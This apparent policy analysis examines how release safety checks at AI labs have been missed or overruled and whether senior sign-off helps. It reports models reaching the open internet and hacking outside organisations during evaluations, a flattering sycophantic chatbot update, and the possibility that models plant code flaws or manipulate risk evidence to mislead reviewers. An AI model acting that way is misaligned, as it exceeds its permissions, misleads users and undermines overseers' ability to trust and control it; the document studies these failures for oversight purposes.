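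Companies often reward speed. An interviewee called Jae said that promotions depended on shipping products, so anyone who held up a launch could damage a colleague's career as well as their own. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, leaders resisted responsible-AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Some studies also found that even the middle and senior managers who worked on responsible AI tended to assign new staff to product development rather than to responsible AI.

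These accounts come mostly from people describing their bosses, and they may be inclined to blame missed checks on someone more powerful. Smith and colleagues also recruited some of their interviewees through a large technology company and others through earlier interviewees, so people with a particular interest in responsible AI may have been more likely to take part. But a junior employee who wants to test thoroughly can't add two weeks to the schedule, as a vice-president often can.

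## How release checks at AI companies have been missed, shortened or overruled

No AI company appears to publish a full log of its release checks and who carried them out. The most direct evidence of how staff treat these checks comes from failures that journalists, outside critics or the companies themselves have made public. Most of these accounts name a company but no individual, so the rank and experience of the people involved are usually unknown.

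Some of the cases look like slips and others like violations. In a few, someone with the power to release a model hears a warning and releases it anyway. These are authorised exceptions, which may be bad decisions but break no rule.

### Going ahead without approval or despite doubts

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their "first release or downstream deployment", as Microsoft put it in a 2023 account of its safety policies. In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on people in India through Bing, without their knowledge or the board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* attributes this to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the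 test.

Microsoft says the two companies did put GPT-4 through the board's review. Both accounts could be true if the board reviewed the model before its public launch in 2023 but had not cleared a test in one country the year before.

If the report is right, this was probably a violation, since Microsoft went ahead after OpenAI had objected. But whoever approved the test may have thought that a limited trial didn't need the board's permission. That person's name and rank are unknown. OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which describes the same test.

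A much better documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

Before a launch, OpenAI's staff ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior, and a set of safety evaluations. Experienced model designers also talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people respond to them. Only some of these checks could block a launch, and those mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Tests for problems such as deception were used more to track progress.

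The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. The release process included no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reaction, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It completed the rollout on a Friday, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

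This was an authorised exception. Staff had done the checks that the process required, and nothing in the process gave the testers a veto.

The OpenAI case is also the closest any of these cases comes to testing the value of experience. The testers knew the Model Spec well, which is OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and they noticed something that the numbers didn't show. But none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no group of inexperienced testers to compare them with.

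Whether it was reasonable to overrule the testers depends partly on how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, which OpenAI does not say. Suppose that ten of every 100 updates have a serious problem, and that testers feel uneasy about eight of those ten. If they also feel uneasy about 36 of the 90 good updates, their doubts are right only 18% of the time:

8 / (8 + 36) ≈ 0.18

If testers feel uneasy about only four of the good updates, their doubts are right 67% of the time, and launching anyway looks reckless. A company could find out how often testers' doubts are right by recording each tester's opinion before every launch and comparing it with the outcome.

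Two OpenAI employees commented publicly on the update, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said it had launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of model behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Neither said in these remarks who approved the launch.

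OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. This gives testers' judgement more weight without making them more senior, but someone still has to decide how much a tester's vague concern should count.

The original release of GPT-4o in May 2024 drew complaints because OpenAI had reportedly compressed the safety tests. An OpenAI representative said that the preparedness team, which tests models for severe risks, had the full support of top executives, according to the Sun Journal. That may well be true, but a team with executive support can still run short of time if the launch date is fixed. It is unknown who set the date for GPT-4o.

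### Missed deadlines and disputed rules

In October 2024, Anthropic published its first review of how well it had followed its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described some of the shortfalls as procedural. The policy's web page, which Anthropic (2026) still updates, lists four:

| Where Anthropic fell short | What it did about it |
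|---|---|
| Finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
| Changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, as an ambiguous passage may have required | Clarified the policy |
| Left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some evaluations | Began tracking such gaps |
| Did not design its tests in one area to establish a safety margin mentioned in the policy | Amended the policy to note the problem |

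Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay seems trivial, but the missing techniques could matter more, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. A record of whether tests were completed on time would flag the delay but count the weak tests as successes.

Three of the four responses changed the policy's text, which can be sensible. Anthropic says the extra three days led to better tests, and that a longer interval should prevent rushed ones. But a longer interval also makes later compliance figures look better for the same work. The evaluations that were three days late would have been almost three months early under the new six-month limit.

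It is unclear whether the delay was a slip or a violation. The teams used the time to improve their tests, but Anthropic doesn't say whether somebody decided to wait or the work overran. It also doesn't give the rank of anyone involved.

Frequent changes also make the rules harder to know. Anthropic put eight versions of the policy into effect between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in the last four months. In February 2026, it expanded the ways for employees to report possible violations and let them make informal inquiries first. That could especially help junior staff, because asking whether a rule applies is easier than accusing a superior of breaking it.

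Outsiders have also accused Anthropic of missing a deadline. Version 3.0 of the policy seemed to give the company 30 days after deploying certain new models internally to publish a discussion of how they affected its risk analysis. A LessWrong forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that it failed to do this for Claude Mythos Preview. The post infers from the model's system card that Anthropic considered the model publicly deployed by 7 April 2026, the day the company announced it. But some outside customers had earlier access through a research programme, which might also count as public deployment. According to the post, Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, identified this possible problem during drafting.

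This may be more a dispute over wording than a violation, because people can disagree in good faith about when a deadline period begins. A checklist item such as "publish within 30 days" is ambiguous unless it specifies which event starts the 30 days.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2025, when security researchers raised concerns about how it had tested GPT-4.1 and reported the results. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's framework focuses on releases with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. Someone therefore has to judge in advance how capable the new model might be. If that person decides it has no plausible chance of reaching a threshold, skipping the heavier checks doesn't violate the framework. It is unknown who made that judgement for GPT-4.1.

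A model can also change after its last test. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had released the same version of their latest flagship that went through the final round of safety evaluations. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said they had. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor training changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the tests and had not mentioned them in the model card, its short public description of the model. It still chose the answer that it had described all further changes, explaining that it gives more detail in its full reports, such as the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro. (The published survey prints the same reply under OpenAI's name, apparently by mistake, so OpenAI's own answer is unclear.)

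These late changes may have been harmless, but OpenAI's sycophantic update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. That is a good reason to repeat at least some tests after even a minor change.

### Safeguards and test environments that staff set up wrongly

The filters that should stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the filters and the logging, so the usual reviewers had no logs to review.

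This looks accidental, because nothing suggests that anyone wanted contractors to have unfiltered models. It is unknown who applied the setting or how experienced that person was.

Later checks didn't catch the mistake either. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the danger from its models as very low, but the staff who prepared it had not considered the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since raised its rating for that period to low. Someone reviewing a release could honestly have ticked "filters running" after looking at the public product, because the people who wrote the list had not thought of the contractor platforms, where the filters were off. An experienced reviewer using the same list would probably have ticked it too.

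Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent through the platforms in those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The 30 transcripts are a small sample of the most important group. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its contractors, and that person's transcripts would be among the 378. The calculation used earlier for harmless omissions gives an upper limit on how many of them could be concerning:

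(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.095

With 95% confidence, up to about 36 of the 378 transcripts could have been concerning, though the real number may be zero. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But staff could have found out how many transcripts were concerning by reading the other 348.

The same risk report disclosed other mistakes. The Next Web notes that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. If a test was in a model's training data, the result may not show how the model would behave otherwise, even if staff ran the test perfectly. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document by thezvi (2026), also lists an instance of AI agents having access to sensitive resources without monitoring.

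On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems outside the company during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces them to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment, which left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In its report on the incidents, Anthropic wrote that Claude "was told it was operating in a simulation without internet access", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*.

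The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal when testing what a model can do, so someone needed to make sure that the test environment was isolated. Isolation is a good item for a do-confirm checklist because a tester can check it by trying to reach an outside website before the evaluation starts. When two organisations share the work, each may assume that the other has checked, much as some product managers trusted that other teams had reviewed a launch. It is unknown whether this happened here, or how senior whoever set up the environment was.

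On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's testing. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so an isolation check would have found nothing wrong with the set-up.

According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident Anthropic had disclosed by then took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth incident took place even earlier, in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, after scanning about 481 million transcripts.

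Anthropic also says its audits before release did not show how badly the models could behave in this situation. It has since added tests for it, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution. Other changes apply to everyone who runs a test. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists new rules for third-party testers and better containment and monitoring, and reports that Anthropic was moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. These changes do not depend on finding more senior people to do the checks.

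The OpenAI failure that prompted Anthropic's review, the attack on Hugging Face, also took place during an evaluation. OpenAI called it a "significant security incident", according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. OpenAI later reported what had happened and published an independent review by METR. It is unknown who approved the evaluation's set-up or how senior they were.

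### When outside testers get the model

The order in which a company does its checks can matter as much as whether it does them. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment, which it defined as many teams having access to the model for normal use. Five of the nine companies returned the survey, but only two answered this question:

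| Company | When outside tests finished |
|---|---|
| Meta | Before broad internal use |
| OpenAI | After broad internal use |
| Anthropic | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified |
| Z.ai | Commissioned no outside tests |

In an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute survey, one company said it tested models before broad internal use, and another said it tested them after. A third had finished its outside tests for scheming, situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) and cyber-offence before broad internal use, but not necessarily the rest.

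OpenAI's answer doesn't mean that anybody skipped a check, since the tests took place before the public release and the company's process allowed staff to use the model first. But OpenAI told the institute that a model with strong hacking abilities could be dangerous inside the company, for example by sabotaging research. An outside test that finishes after hundreds of employees have started using the model can't protect them from that risk in the first weeks of use. OpenAI also has a monitoring system that reviews what its internal coding agents do, but such a system can only catch problems once the model is in use.

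Outside evaluators also had little time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said the longest continuous access they gave any outside evaluator was between two and three weeks, less than the twenty business days the EU's Code of Practice recommends. Other evaluators may have had much less.

Companies can't always get the tests they want. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to evaluate the model directly, partly for lack of capacity. The release could therefore have had one fewer report even if an experienced release manager had done everything right.

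### Why these cases don't give a compliance rate

Here are the cases together. "Exception" means that someone entitled to make the decision apparently made it.

| Case | Check that was due | What happened | Type | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Approval by a joint safety board | Microsoft reportedly went ahead without it | Violation, if the report is right | Someone at Microsoft, rank unknown |
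| GPT-4o, 2024 | Safety tests | OpenAI reportedly compressed them | Unclear | Unknown |
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2024 | Tests every three months | Three days late, some of them weak | Unclear | Unknown |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Review by expert testers | OpenAI launched despite their doubts | Exception | Unknown; the testers were experienced |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | Testing and reporting | Critics found them inadequate | Disputed | Unknown |
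| Contractor platforms, 2025–26 | Filters for biological weapons | Off for eleven months | Slip | Unknown |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Description of changes after testing | Missing from the model card | Unclear | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Published discussion of risk | Allegedly late | Disputed | Unknown |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations, 2026 | Isolated test environment | Connected to the internet | Slip | Unknown |
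| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Contained evaluation | Models attacked an outside company | Unclear | Unknown |

The failure rate can't be calculated from these ten cases, which span about four years, because nobody outside the companies knows how many checks they did in that time. Ten failures would be 1% of 1,000 checks or 0.01% of 100,000. Some of the rows also cover several failures.

The count of failures is also incomplete. Anthropic took months to find its contractor gap and the misconfigured evaluations, so other mistakes may still be undiscovered. After finding the gap, the company wrote that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

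Companies also control much of what outsiders learn. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that pre-release test results are confidential unless it approves their publication, and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. This doesn't mean that it hides bad results. METR has published findings after OpenAI's review and said that the redactions had not altered its conclusions. But an evaluator who felt rushed may have no easy way to say so publicly.

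A company can look worse because it is more open. Four of the ten cases concern Anthropic, which received the highest overall grade in the institute's index, a C+. DeepSeek and Mistral both received an F and don't appear in the table at all. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Checks due | Checks missed | Share of misses made public | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open company | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 50% | 10 |
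| Secretive company | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 5% | 5 |

The secretive company misses five times as many checks but appears to have half as many failures. Regulators or customers who punished companies based on such a list would give the open company a reason to stop reporting. If it stopped, other companies would also have less reason to look for their own incidents, which Anthropic started doing only after OpenAI had reported one.

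Changes to the rules also make violations harder to compare over time. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, saying the new version better tracked the threat that concerned it. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" people seeking such weapons, while the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's August report says its models may give these people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The same model could therefore require different safeguards under the two versions, and violations before and after the change would be counted against different rules.

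These cases are even less useful for comparing ranks. Only people with considerable authority can overrule a release check, so they account for all failures of that kind. Journalists are also more likely to write about an executive who ignored a safety board than about a new engineer who forgot to save a test result. Suppose senior and junior staff each mishandle 50 checks, and the public hears about ten of the senior staff's failures and one of the junior staff's. Senior staff would look ten times worse despite having the same number of failures.

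Senior people sometimes disagree with one another. Anthropic's August report includes a review of the draft by Claude, which had access to internal messages and documents. According to The Next Web, Claude wrote that the decision to raise the company's estimate of one risk "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides. Researchers who asked only whether "senior staff" favoured caution would get no clear answer from this episode.

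Calculating a real compliance rate would require a list of every check that was due, including those that went well, and the name of whoever did each one. Someone independent would then need to examine a random sample to see whether people had done the checks properly. The NTSB asked for other operators' flight recordings after the Bedford crash for much the same reason. AI companies probably already have some similar records for ordinary releases, such as test logs and approvals, but outsiders have mostly seen records from releases that went wrong.

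## Whether the evidence carries over to AI, and what senior sign-off adds

Without records from ordinary releases, predictions about how senior staff at AI companies behave have to rely on evidence from pilots, doctors and software teams. This analogy assumes that the checks are similar in kind, that people respond to them in similar ways, and that the organisations are similar enough. If all three assumptions hold, an AI company should expect experience beyond the first few years to add little to compliance, and the example its leaders set to have a larger effect.

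Researchers disagree about how closely AI resembles older industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes three positions. Some think AI companies could adopt the controls of other dangerous industries with only minor changes. Others have tried hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices on machine-learning systems, and found that the methods reveal real hazards but that the systems also need continuous monitoring after release. A third group would base controls on a different industry for each kind of harm, such as finance for deliberate misuse.

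Kierans and colleagues favour the third position, which is to judge each finding separately. They write about legal liability, not about how staff treat a checklist, but the same approach makes sense for seniority. For example, a finding about habit may carry over to AI even if a finding about professional licences does not.

This table lists the main differences and how each probably changes the effects of experience and rank. These changes are inferences, since nobody has measured them. Where rank "matters more", it could raise or lower compliance by a larger amount.

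| How AI release checks differ | Experience | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Many are long, rare and need judgement | Years matter less, measured skill more | Matters more |
| Rules and risks change quickly | Recent work helps more, older work less | A weaker sign of knowledge |
| Harm may appear late or never be traced | Helps less, and may mislead | Matters more |
| Staff have no licence to lose | Helps slightly less | Little change |
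| Neutral observers are rare | More room for bad habits | Matters more |
| Companies write many of their own rules | Little change | Matters much more |

### Whether the checks are alike

The flight-control check that the Bedford crew skipped is brief and has the same correct result on every flight. A full evaluation of a model's capabilities in biology can take weeks, and staff then have to judge what the result means.

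Some AI checks are closer to the cockpit kind. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff use automated "scalable evaluations" to keep up with frequent releases. They also use "deep dives", which may involve human experts, to check the automated results. Confirming that an automated test ran is a lot like confirming that a switch is on, and a veteran could just as easily confirm it without looking.

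Staff at AI companies may also have to decide whether a check is due at all, whereas pilots don't decide before each flight whether to check the flaps. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an updated model needs a new full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and staff believe the added capability could undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks.

OpenAI has acknowledged a similar difficulty with safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks that it wants to build up to. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company calls them "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

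A pilot who flies twice a day, 200 days a year, does the same check 4,000 times in ten years. A researcher who works on six releases a year does a biology evaluation at most 60 times in the same period, and the evaluation may change each time. The researcher is less likely to form an automatic habit but also gets less practice. Skill probably matters more in running an evaluation than in checking a flap lever, and years in the field are a poor measure of that skill.

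Rank probably matters more for these long checks because senior people usually control the staff and time the checks need, and because juniors may find it harder to question a judgement than to point out a missed step.

Knowledge of the rules also goes out of date quickly. Someone who returned from six months' leave in mid-July 2026 would have missed five new versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), however long they had worked at the company. Managers can fall behind too, since promotion often takes people away from running tests themselves.

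### Whether people respond alike

Pilots, nurses and surgeons have very different training, yet they all sometimes confirm a checklist item without checking it. That is a good reason to expect AI researchers to do the same. The evidence carries over less well for behavior that depends on the consequences of a missed check, because those consequences are different in AI.

A surgical team that leaves a sponge in a patient will often find out, but if someone uses a model to help plan an attack eight months after its release, investigators may never learn which model it was, let alone which test the developer skipped. According to Kodama and Chen, California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must also analyse the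 root causes of serious incidents. These rules should help trace some harms to a missed check, but only after someone has noticed the incident.

With so little feedback, people learn less from a long career about which checks matter, and a long run of skipped checks that caused no harm can mislead them more. Rank may also have more influence for the same reason. If a senior and a junior researcher disagree about whether a test was good enough, and no later event shows who was right, the senior researcher's opinion will probably prevail.

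Pilots and surgeons can lose their licences for serious violations, but AI researchers don't need a licence. California fines the company, rather than the researcher, up to $1 million per violation for breaking a safety framework. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest companies. This weakens the argument that veterans comply because they have more to lose, although a researcher can still lose a job or a reputation. I wouldn't give this difference much weight, since the Bedford pilots had licences and still skipped the check.

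AI companies have had no routine equivalent of the airlines' cockpit observers, but OpenAI has taken a step towards one. In November 2026, it signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get some of the internal resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, monitoring systems and technical documentation. They can also talk to the staff who do the work. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

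These assessors will mainly study models and safeguards, not whether individual people did particular checks. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an engineer told Apollo that her team usually skips a test, the public might never hear about it. Thezvi also argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

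### Whether the organisations are alike

People with enough rank at an AI company can change a safety check itself, whereas a surgeon can refuse to do a checklist but can't rewrite it between patients. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Needing the board's approval makes it harder to change a rule on impulse, but if senior staff do relax a requirement, everyone can comply fully with the weaker policy.

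Senior staff may also have more discretion than before over whether to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. That fixed rule left less to the judgement of the person who signs than the policy in force since February 2026, which commits Anthropic to delaying only in narrower circumstances, for example when it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

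OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its own required safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. A junior evaluator can check whether a filter works, but is unlikely to decide whether a competitor's behavior justifies a weaker one.

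The evidence therefore carries over best to slips on short, repeated checks and worst to decisions about which checks to require. Rank probably matters more at AI companies than in an operating theatre, so it is important to know who signs off and who can stop them.

### Who recommends and who decides

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment, then tell the board and the Trust what they decided. If their case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of updates.

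Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying it. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

These rules may be changing. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Under the process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. The company's determinations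 "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear whether the group sees all of them.

Google DeepMind can't publicly release a model that has reached one of its framework's capability levels until the "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The framework doesn't name that function. Elsewhere, Google (2026) identifies the Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. It also says that a council on artificial general intelligence, made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, complements the launch forums. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk calls the framework's governance section, a single short paragraph, "thin".

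| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must approve if the case relies on rivals' risks |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | Board |
| Google DeepMind | Not named in the framework | Launch Review forum | Not stated in the framework |

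The two companies that name individuals choose them by rank or office. Anthropic requires outside reviewers to have significant experience and expertise in evaluating dangerous abilities, but its policy sets no similar requirement for the two people who sign, though they may well have both. A chief executive's signature mainly shows that someone with authority accepted the risk, and is little evidence of whether anyone with the right skills examined the tests.

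Sign-off is also a stronger check if the signer has agreed in advance when to refuse. All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 included some form of accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment.

### What a senior signature adds

One argument for senior sign-off is accountability. Many software teams assume that another team has already examined a product, and this is harder to assume when a named person has to sign. If a test turns out to be missing, colleagues and regulators know whom to ask.

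A senior signer may also have a wider view. The biology team knows its own results, while the signer can see that the security review is unfinished, or that several small changes add up to a large one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, and so can notice when a customer deal conflicts with the safety policy.

The strongest argument for senior sign-off is probably that senior staff can order a delay. In its November post, OpenAI said it had paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A junior evaluator could have recommended those steps but almost certainly lacked the authority to order them.

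However, the people with this power also have a commercial stake in the launch. A chief executive answers for revenue as well as safety, and may have set the release date. The OpenAI executives who receive the Safety Advisory Group's advice also choose its members, who may therefore hesitate to disagree with them too often.

Signers are also far from the work and usually read only a summary, whose writer has already decided which doubts to leave out. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance procedures. Similarly, an AI release file can have every required signature and still omit the result that worried the testers.

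Approval can become a habit, much as checking a switch can. Suppose staff mishandle an important test in 10% of releases, and a signer who reads the evidence carefully notices half of these failures. Careful reading would reduce the share that gets through to 5%. If the signer reads carefully only one time in five and otherwise just approves, the share is:

10% × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 9%

Staff may also take less care if they expect a superior to catch their mistakes. If that raises the share of mishandled tests from 10% to 12%, the same inattentive signer lets 10.8% through, more than the 10% that would get through with no signer.

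A company could test whether its signers read what they approve by occasionally giving them a practice file with a known gap. It could also record how often they refuse or ask for more evidence. A signer who has approved 50 releases in a row may have done so because all 50 were good, but the practice files would help show whether they were still reading the files carefully.

Junior staff can provide some protection against a signer who is careless or has a conflict of interest. Anthropic shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees and lets staff report possible violations anonymously. Any such report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. These measures let many people check the signer's work, but they depend on someone being willing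 to object.

### Reviewing code that AI has written

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write code, including code for tests and safeguards. They could respond by having a senior engineer approve AI-assisted changes before they take effect. This could work well for a small number of changes, but it quickly becomes difficult as the number grows.

If five engineers each write 200 lines of code a day and a senior colleague can carefully review 500 lines an hour, reviewing their work takes her two hours a day. If AI tools increase their output fivefold, the same review takes ten hours a day. She can skim, read only some of the changes, or make the team slow down. More experience might let her read somewhat faster, but probably not five times faster without missing things.

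When a junior engineer writes a strange piece of code, the reviewer can ask why. If a model wrote it, the engineer may not know. The reviewer could check the tests instead, but the same model may have written those too, and a misunderstanding in the code can reappear in the test that should catch it.

A model might also mislead the reviewer deliberately. OpenAI's framework lists a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, for instance by planting vulnerabilities in their code, among the abilities that need more research. Anthropic's policy raises the related problem that once models can automate AI research, they may produce much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments, so reviewers should consider the possibility that a model has manipulated the evidence. A senior reviewer's experience with human mistakes may not help much here, because a person who forgets a check isn't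 trying to hide it.

Reading a random sample closely is more realistic than reading everything, but it is good only at finding repeated problems. If a reviewer examines 10% of changes and always recognises a flaw when she sees it, she has a 10% chance of catching a single flawed change. If the same flaw appears in 20 changes, the chance of catching at least one is much higher:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

Companies therefore need other protections against a rare but serious flaw, such as tests written independently of the code. They can also use software to monitor what the models do. OpenAI said in November that it monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. A senior engineer can check that these protections exist and have been tested. She can also use her rank to limit how much code the team submits, which may prevent more mistakes than reading it faster would.

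### A study that could answer the question

An AI company could measure the effects of experience, expertise and rank directly, using the checklist items it requires before release. To calculate any compliance rate, the study would need a full list of the checks that were due, including those that staff postponed or had permission to skip. It would also have to record how difficult each check was and who had authority over the person doing it. Independent reviewers should judge the work without knowing who did it.

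The researchers would have to record the three parts of seniority separately:

| What to record | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Experience | Years in the field, years at the company, and releases checked in the past year |
| Expertise | Score on a practice evaluation with a known hidden fault |
| Rank | Job level, and whether the person can delay or approve a release |

Senior people often get the hardest work, so the company should assign suitable checks at random among people qualified to do them. It can't assign rank at random, but it could vary who leads the gate meeting to see whether the team does more checks when a senior leader takes part. When somebody misses a check, an interviewer who has no say in their pay or promotion could ask whether they forgot it or chose to skip it.

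How many checks would this take? Suppose one group does 80% of its checks as intended and the other does 90%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists. The number of independent observations needed in each group is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

That is roughly 200 per group. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. The middle term reflects how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the square of the difference the study is designed to detect.

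But checks by the same team are not independent, because teammates share a manager, a deadline and habits. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, which is zero if teammates are no more alike than strangers. With 20 observations from each team and a correlation of 0.05, the required number rises by a factor of:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

The study would then need about 390 observations per group, or 780 in total, from about 40 teams. This assumes that each team belongs entirely to one group, as it would if researchers compared teams led by senior staff with teams led by junior staff. If most teams included both senior and junior staff, researchers could compare colleagues under the same conditions and might need fewer observations.

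Detecting a smaller difference would take a much larger study. Telling 85% from 90%, for example, takes about 680 independent observations per group, or about 1,330 with the same clustering.

Separating rank from experience is also expensive, because the two usually go together. If their correlation is 0.8, the uncertainty about each one's own effect grows as though the study had lost nearly two-thirds of its observations:

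1 / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 2.8

The required sample would rise from 390 people per group to roughly 1,080. Researchers could reduce that number by deliberately including a larger share of people who break the usual pattern, such as veteran evaluators with no management role and executives who joined recently.

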